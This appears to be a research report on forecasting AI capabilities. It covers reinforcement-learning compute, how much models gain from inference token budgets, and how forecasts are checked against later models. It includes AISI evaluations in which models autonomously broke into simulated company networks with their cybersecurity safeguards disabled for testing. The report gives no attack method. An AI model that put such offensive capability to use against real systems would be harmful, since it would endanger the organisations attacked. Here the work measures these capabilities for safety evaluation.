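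Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from using a second model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B would have gained five percentage points on MATH from working together if their errors were independent, but they gained only 1.6.

Checkers also share mistakes. When eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Asking for nine judgements instead of one hardly changed the results on those problems, but it improved results on GPQA by as much as 4.8 points. A checker can even lower the success rate when there is only one attempt per problem. In that setting, discarding the fixes that a checker rejected cut the rate on SWE-Bench Verified from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent.

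For many tasks, such as open-ended writing or advice on an ambiguous question, there is no easy way to check an answer. Extra reasoning also can't supply a specific fact the model never learned, unless the model can look it up.

A forecaster can partly tell these cases apart by recording coverage as well as the accuracy of the submitted answers. If both have stopped rising, more attempts of the same kind are unlikely to help, and progress probably requires a better model or additional tools. If coverage is still rising but accuracy is flat, the model can produce correct answers that the system fails to select. A better checker could then raise the score suddenly, without a new training run for the forecaster to observe.

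## Counting reinforcement learning and reasoning training

A model can make good use of a large token budget only if its developer has trained it to. That training also takes compute, which forecasts based on pre-training don't count. Leaving it out made little difference when the amount was small, but the amount has since grown large enough to matter.

### How developers train a reasoning model

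Developers use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the procedure for a model that uses 35 billion parameters per token. The model attempts each problem up to 128 times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to

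(R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets one attempt in four right, the correct attempt has a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. Microsoft therefore trained only on problems that the model solved in 10 to 80 per cent of its attempts. Developers also start from a pre-trained model, because training can't reinforce correct answers that a model never produces.

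Microsoft's model had seen no examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning. Attempts with more reasoning steps are often more accurate, so training reinforces them and the outputs grow longer. Microsoft raised the output limit in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens per attempt.

Much of the effect comes from changing which strategies the model uses. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Only 12.7 per cent of its answers followed a strategy that the original model had not used in its 16 answers to the same question. Making a model use its existing abilities more reliably may take much less compute than teaching it new ones, which would help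 explain why short training runs had large effects at first.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. That was 3.75 per cent of the model's pre-training compute, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

### What the first reasoning models gained

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute a model would need to match the gains from reasoning training. They fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it had used. Estimates for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude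 models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more compute to train than the models they were built on.

The estimate is rough, partly because outsiders have to guess which model each reasoning model came from. The GPT models on the curve also differ in their pre-training methods, so the curve may be too steep and the estimated gain too small. The gain varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken showed very little. They suspect tasks with checkable answers benefit most, but they found exceptions. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers, although GPT-4.5 was known for its writing and had probably taken more compute to train.

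The largest problem is that reasoning models also write more when they answer. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain in the Claude models to training and half to longer reasoning. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), attributes most of it to longer outputs. Both compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6, and assume the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added.

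Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different output lengths and extended it to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between that point and the older model's score is the gain from training at equal length. On the hardest MATH problems, training added 6 percentage points and longer outputs added 28. The figures were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, and 4 and 45 on a mock version of AIME. Ho and Berg got a more even split partly because they credited training with everything the newer model gained with its extended reasoning switched off, even though it still wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model.

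Reasoning training let the model make productive use of about 30 times as many tokens, so Ord doesn't dismiss it as unimportant. But a forecaster who multiplies effective compute by ten for reasoning training, and then adds a separate term for the larger token budget, counts much of the gain twice.

### The 10,000-fold estimate

Ord's second finding is about scaling up reinforcement learning further. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's AIME scores, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. Both graphs covered a hundredfold increase in compute.

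With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points per order of magnitude. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points per order of magnitude. To gain the same 60 points through reinforcement learning alone, the model would need 60 / 16.5, or 3.6, orders of magnitude more of it, a factor of about 4,000. Ord rounds the reinforcement learning slope to half the inference slope, which gives four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000.

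A later OpenAI graph, covering o1 and its successor o3, supports the rounder figure. As reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold, the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent, or about 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. If the score rises half as fast with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises it about as much as three times as much inference. This fits another comparison, in which o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens.

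Using the exchange rate between training and inference from the previous section, Ord guesses that it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. Developers could still benefit from scaling reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. The next table shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute affects total training compute.

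| Reinforcement learning before, as a share of pre-training | After | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5× |

A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. For a developer in that position, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would greatly increase total training compute. A forecaster who treats the gains of 2024 and 2025 as a steady improvement in training efficiency would therefore overestimate the gains from further reinforcement learning by the same methods.

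In its reply of February 2026, Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, and Ord's comparison of slopes doesn't measure that benefit. Epoch AI also considers the figure of 10,000 weakly supported, because it depends on a few points read from graphs without numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers matter less, since Ord also found a version with relative compute marked, which is enough to calculate a slope. The more serious problem is that there are so few points, and nearly all of them come from one company and one mathematics competition.

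Better algorithms may also have changed the slope since o1 and o3. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of the widely used GRPO. If OpenAI's slope also doubled, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would match 100 times as much inference. But those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they show only that the slope can change.

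### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a formula that predicts the results of reinforcement learning. They settled on an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for their best method. With that value, the model has made 10 per cent of its gain at a third of C_mid and 90 per cent at three times C_mid, so most of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute.

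The ceiling applies to a fixed model, method and set of problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment. Longer outputs also raised it but slowed early progress, so a method that looks worse in a small run can perform better in a large one. A larger model outperformed one with 8 billion parameters after a sixth as much reinforcement learning.

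When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it closely predicted the results at 100,000. They tested the model on problems held back from the collection it trained on, where performance is easier to predict than it is elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues tried other kinds of task and extrapolated to almost twice the compute. Their predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

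They also compared the S-curve with a straight line, on which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two fitted the early results about equally well and then diverged. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the scores of one trained on both mathematics and code levelled off below the straight line's predictions.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports straight-line gains on the training problems and smooth gains on tasks the model had not trained on. Microsoft AI reports straight-line gains over thousands of training steps. These results show that large runs can improve steadily, but not where the ceiling is. The published tests of prediction extrapolate by a factor of about two or three, far too little to settle a dispute about factors of 10,000.

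Reinforcement learning can also change how much a model gains from repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues most often found that success on the first attempt rose while the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts fell, especially in mathematics. On a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, first-attempt success rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. A forecaster therefore can't measure the benefit of repeated attempts on a pre-trained model and assume that it will be the same after reinforcement learning.

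Pre-training still matters for what reinforcement learning can achieve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They describe the result as

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the loss after pre-training, C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term, f(L), is the score at that reference amount, and g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in C_RL adds. A lower pre-training loss predicted a higher score after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models trained on more text improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematics.

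The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grew with total compute, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. If this holds for large language models, a forecaster can keep the pre-training curve and add a term for reinforcement learning, but needs separate compute figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the old pattern in which more capable models used more training compute. OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many tasks.

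Epoch AI's illustration uses round numbers, not OpenAI's actual costs. In it, reasoning training allows a tenfold cut in pre-training, which lowers the total cost from $202 million to $22 million at equal performance. The real GPT-4.5 may have cost much more than that, because Epoch AI elsewhere puts its cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4. The tenfold cut is also approximate and depends on the benchmark.

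Applying reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 might have produced a still better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training needs many experiments and carefully built tasks, both of which take longer with a large model, and competitors were already ahead in coding. Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A single run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for about three months, and OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve customers and run experiments.

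The case shows that a new method can outweigh a tenfold difference in compute, but not that developers no longer benefit from larger runs. Epoch AI expected the next model to use more compute than GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning would soon make up so much of training compute that tripling it would nearly triple the total. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

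### The final run and the research behind it

All of these comparisons concern the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI leaves out the trial runs that prepare for it, often called derisking runs. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs account for only a small part of research compute spending at three companies.

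| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. A company that spends a tenth of its research budget on final runs could also double the size of those runs without increasing the budget.

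These are shares of dollars spent, and the shares of FLOP could differ. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently. If the rates are 25 and 10 per cent, a chip performs two-fifths as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pre-training. The 3.75 per cent figure for R1-Zero appears to be based on GPU-hours, so the equivalent figure in FLOP was probably smaller.

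### When inference produces training data

More inference makes each answer more expensive for the user. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord describes how a developer can also use inference inside the laboratory to train better models. The developer gives its best model a very large token budget and trains the next model on the results, so that it reaches similar answers with less inference. That next model can use a large budget to produce still better training data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in this way. A search found better moves than the neural network would have chosen alone, and training then taught the network to choose them directly.

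Reinforcement learning already does something similar, since the model learns from its own attempts. Microsoft AI goes further by training each new pre-trained model on about a million successful pieces of reasoning that the old model produced during reinforcement learning. This is enough for the new model to match the old one before reinforcement learning continues. Microsoft got weaker results when it used only reasoning from the final version of the old model, possibly because the examples were less varied.

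Reasoning data takes little compute to generate once a model can reason. Generating a million pieces of reasoning, each 20,000 tokens long, takes about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 35 billion active parameters. Pre-training the same model on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4,500 times as much. The reinforcement learning that taught the first model to reason takes additional compute, but later models can benefit from it without repeating it.

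According to Ho and Berg, DeepSeek-V3 too learned partly from a version of R1 built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. Meta gives evidence that models can learn to shorten long reasoning. With a penalty on thinking time, Muse Spark first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its answers grew longer.

These examples show that developers can pass reasoning ability from one model to the next, but not how much a model gains from each round or how many rounds would help. A game of Go has a clear winner, but most tasks have no equally reliable check on whether the new training data is better than the old.

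### Whether to count the teacher's compute

When one model generates training data for another, the second model's training compute depends on what the forecaster counts. Epoch AI raises the question without settling it. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model and 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. A larger model, which took 10^26 FLOP to train, uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data for the smaller model.

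| What the total includes | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| And reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| And generating the data | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| And training the teacher | 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP |

The largest total is 11.5 times the smallest. Mertens and colleagues found a relation between compute and MMLU-Pro scores under which a difference that large would raise a predicted score from 50 to about 70 per cent.

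Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. A forecaster should leave it out when estimating how soon a follower can match an existing capability, because that training has already been done, but include it when estimating how much compute it takes to create a capability for the first time. However, adding the full amount to every student's total would count the same run many times, and it is hard to say where a chain like DeepSeek's begins. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that other models played a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training, which makes the boundary even harder to draw.

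Omitting some compute does little harm if it is the same fraction of every model's total, because all the points on the graph move by the same distance. But if the fraction changes, the omission distorts the trend. If models two years ago had no teacher and little reinforcement learning, and the forecaster counts only pre-training, the missing factor of 11.5 would look like a 3.4-fold gain in training efficiency each year. That is more than the yearly gain Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023.

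A forecaster could detect part of this error by comparing models with equal pre-training compute and equal token budgets. If one model is far ahead on mathematics and code but not on factual knowledge, the likely reason is reinforcement learning or training data from a teacher model. Outsiders could tell which only if developers published the compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation separately, and named any models that supplied training data.

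## Choosing the inference budget for a capability test

If every model gets the same token budget and that budget is too small, a model that could have solved a task runs out of tokens and gets the same score as one that could never have solved it. The first model's score is then too low, and if this error grows with each generation of models, the forecaster will also underestimate the rate of improvement.

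### Larger budgets on seven sets of tests

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured how much recent models gain from larger budgets. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, the hard part of HealthBench, TerminalBench (in which a model works by typing commands into a computer) and SWE-Bench Pro (problems from real software projects). They also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted the first, a set of 71 short exercises, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The largest budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones.

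A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. When its working text grew too long, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier parts. On the five benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five with only confirmation that the answer had been saved. An attempt ended when the model ran out of tokens, kept submitting the same answer or, with feedback, submitted a correct one. The cybersecurity tests used five attempts per task, all with feedback.

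The next table compares scores at the usual budget, or the top of the usual range, with scores at the expanded budget. The last column shows the average gain in score for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
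| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little because its budget rose by only 37 per cent. For the same proportional increase in tokens, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks are estimates, because published tests limit the time or the number of steps instead of the tokens. The gains are larger from a lower starting budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25 per cent.

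The average gains are imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures, but if they are standard deviations across the six models, those for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the average gains. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each task is worth 8.3 points and the average gain equals about one and a half tasks.

### What counts as a success

The study counts an attempt as successful if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. A user who can't check the answers would do worse. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

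Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it did not. On the other four benchmarks, feedback made a difference of four points or less. Such feedback is realistic in programming, where a user can run the code, but on an exam question it requires someone who already knows the answer. A larger budget raised the Humanity's Last Exam score by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it, and the 8.3-point gain is therefore the better guide to ordinary use.

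Lucky guesses and lenient marking probably explain little of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. The study left out multiple-choice questions, and two stronger models re-marked a sample of submissions. Of the 2,186 answers they marked wrong, the automatic marker had accepted only one.

The meaning of a flat result also depends on why the attempts ended. On HealthBench, almost every attempt ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and at most 0.5 per cent used the full budget of 10 million tokens. The models had run out of new answers, so the result is weak evidence about methods that would have kept them working. On TerminalBench, a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

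A tester can also divide the same tokens among several separate attempts. Splitting the largest budget across ten attempts raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent on FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test that allows only one long attempt can therefore understate what a model can achieve with the same number of tokens, especially on short questions.

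### The curve of score against tokens

A tester can get the score at every budget from one set of attempts by running each attempt up to the largest budget and recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then. For example, if three of five attempts succeed, after 0.8, 3 and 9 million tokens, the score is 20 per cent at 1 million tokens, 40 per cent at 5 million and 60 per cent at 10 million. Plotting these scores against the logarithm of the tokens shows whether the curve is still rising at the largest budget.

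McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope at the cap, the cap being the largest budget tested:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

For example, a model might score 27 per cent with 25 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of 3 points per doubling of tokens, or about 10 points per tenfold increase (3 / log₁₀ 2). If this rate held, the model would score about 40 per cent with 500 million tokens, so the 30 per cent would be a lower bound on what it can do.

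The study treats a curve as flat if its slope is below one point per tenfold increase in budget, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. Few tests are large enough to detect so small a gain. Five attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity exercises make 355 attempts, so one success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.9 and two give 1.9. One more success can therefore change the classification from flat to rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts per model in each feedback condition, one late success gives a slope of 5.5. Testers should report the number of late successes along with the slope.

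By this measure, the curves were still rising for all ten models on the short cybersecurity exercises at 50 million tokens, and for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones network, apparently for opposite reasons. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not get much further, while its later Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Interpreting a slope near zero therefore requires looking at the score too. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven earlier models on this network and a simulated industrial control system, reports a steady rise with the logarithm of inference compute and no plateau, but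 a trend across several models can hide a flat curve for one of them.

The right-hand end of a curve is often the least certain part, because long attempts are expensive and so fewer are run. AISI's first published curve for Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones averaged 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or succeeds more often on tasks that older models solved only occasionally. McFadyen and colleagues measure these three effects separately. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves at least twice. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach, and reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed.

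The table gives their estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty.

| Test | Reach (points) | Tokens needed per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | No clear change | +60.5 |
| Short cybersecurity exercises | +48.8 | −75% | +21.8 |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | −33% | +14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | No clear change | +22.3 |
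| HealthBench | +9.7 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | +10.2 |

Reach improved on all six tests, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity exercises, reach improved most on the harder tasks. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, so the efficiency figures compare different sets of tasks. On the 27 cybersecurity exercises that every model solved, the reduction was 60 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without that restriction.

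The FrontierMath figures are the least reliable. They come from only 12 tasks in the public part of the benchmark, which newer models may have seen in training. The averages also hide tasks on which newer models do worse than their predecessors. AISI reports that these make up roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test.

The definition of reach usually excludes tasks that a model rarely solves. A model that solves a task 10 per cent of the time has only a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least twice in ten attempts, so the task will usually count as beyond its reach. This makes the measure less sensitive to luck, but it can understate what the model can do for someone who can keep trying and needs only one success.

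### Why a small budget can hide progress

A test with a small token budget shows gains in efficiency, because newer models finish more of the old tasks before the tokens run out, but it may not show that they can also complete tasks that older models could not. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity exercises, AISI found that a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long requires about five to ten times as many tokens. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones only the newest models can do. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

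On AISI's cybersecurity exercises, testing with a small token budget substantially understated progress. Among models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60 per cent faster when AISI measured them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, and growth 60 per cent faster would shorten that to 2.9 months. Over a year, time horizons would grow sixfold at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one, for the same models and tasks.

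The larger budget does not always favour newer models. On both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newer model gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the gain was almost unrelated to release date. The pairs come from only six models, so even 12 out of 15 is weak evidence that newer models gain more.

A small token cap is still useful. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable, and that without it success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI reports that even with the cap, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve nearly all of the longest tasks, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. AISI's estimate that the best models reach a time horizon of 14 hours with 50 million tokens therefore extrapolates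 beyond the tasks it tested. A larger budget keeps attempts from stopping too early, but it also makes a shortage of hard tasks more obvious.

### The Zero Energy result

AISI has since built harder tests, including Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

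The two models got the same score at very different costs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Given these medians, a cap of $168 per run would have turned about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes into failures, and at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11. A tester using that cap would have reported that GPT-6 Astra usually fails, even though it succeeded every time with a larger budget.

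The test conditions limit what we can infer from the result about attacks on real companies. AISI disabled the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the result doesn't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Disabling the safeguards makes sense in a capability test, but the setup error makes the success rate harder to interpret. The number of runs also limits how precisely the success rate can be estimated, since even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as low as 78 per cent.

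### A procedure for choosing the budget

The first step is to decide which users the test should represent and how much they would pay. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Almost anyone could pay that, and a criminal group could pay far more than the $168 cost of a typical Zero Energy run. A test should therefore include both a budget an individual could afford and one a well-funded organisation could afford.

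The budget should also allow for falling prices. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, found that the cost of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. If that rate continues, a $168 run will cost $17 to $34 a year later, so a test meant to forecast what individuals will be able to do next year needs five to ten times the budget they would pay for today. Falling prices also affect when a developer must test a model again.

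Irregular, a security company that partners with AISI, proposes cost per success as another guide. This is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets, where almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests choosing the budget where cost per success is lowest, but that budget can still be too small to show the most a model can do. If $1 attempts succeed 5 per cent of the time and $10 attempts succeed 30 per cent of the time, a success costs $20 at the small budget and $33 at the large one. A test that stopped at the small budget would miss most of what the model can do in one attempt.

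The next step is to run every attempt up to the largest budget and plot the success rate against the budget. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 exercises cost about $3,600 per model. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only after 10 to 50 million tokens, so stopping at 10 million would save money but miss them. Testers can save some of this money by using optstop, a tool released by AISI that stops a test where the estimates are already precise or stable and continues it where they are uncertain.

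Predicting the score at a large budget from shorter attempts would take even less compute, and AISI is working on methods for this. Extending a straight line is risky because some curves flatten. AISI notes that results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, suggest that gains may not continue at large budgets for all software tasks.

After the attempts, the tester calculates the curve's slope at the cap and checks why the failed attempts ended. If many ran out of tokens and the curve is still rising, the budget was too small. If most ended because the model repeated itself, a larger budget alone will change little, though different tools or separate attempts might help. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether reach has stopped rising with more compute.

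If the curve has not flattened, the report should say so and give the slope. In the earlier example, the result would be at least 30 per cent with 50 million tokens, still rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The report should also say how many submissions the model could make and whether it received feedback. *The Inference Gap* argues that safety tests at fixed budgets miss capabilities that appear only with longer reasoning, and calls for tests that take the budget into account. Many published results don't give enough information to tell whether a test missed capabilities in this way. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for the benchmarks in their study, 42 gave no token limit.

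To measure a trend, the tester has to give old and new models the same tasks, range of budgets and rules for submitting answers. Tracking results at both a small and a large budget makes errors easier to notice. If the large-budget trend rises faster than the small-budget one, the small budget is probably stopping newer models before they finish tasks that only they can do.

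## Checking past forecasts against the models that followed

Once testers have given a new model an adequate token budget, a forecaster can compare its score with the forecast. The comparison is fair only if the forecast used no later information. The usual method is to choose a cutoff date, fit a curve to the models released before it, and use the same curve to predict the scores of models released after it. The formula, the benchmarks and the rule for which models count must stay fixed too, because a forecaster who picks them after seeing the new models will make the error look smaller than it would have been at the time.

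An error also means little without a simpler forecast to compare it with. Suppose the best score on a test rose from 30 to 40 to 50 per cent in successive years, and the next year's best was 61. A forecast of 58 based on training compute would have missed by only three points, but extending the earlier scores in a straight line would have given 60, so knowing the compute didn't improve the forecast.

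A compute-based forecast also depends on the new model's training compute, which outsiders rarely know in advance. A forecaster can run the test twice, once with the model's actual compute and once with what people would have guessed at the cutoff date. If only the forecast using the guess fails, the error came from the compute estimate rather than the curve.

### Testing the compute boundary

Researchers at Harvard and Stanford ran a large test of this kind in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, published in February 2026. They used about 5,000 open-weight models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025, and tested about 2,400 more themselves. They assigned each model the pre-training compute of its base model, so post-trained versions of the same base model share one compute figure.

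The formula for the 98 per cent boundary is:

q(C) = y₀ + K / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

C is pre-training compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + K is the highest score the curve can reach. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. The fit weights a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so only about 2 per cent of models end up above it. The top score alone could be misleading. For example, a version of Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48 per cent on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8 per cent.

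They divided the leaderboard models by date into a period up to June 2024 and the three quarters that followed. They fitted the boundary to each period and checked it against the next.

| Task | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the boundary hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 56% | Yes |
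| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | Yes |
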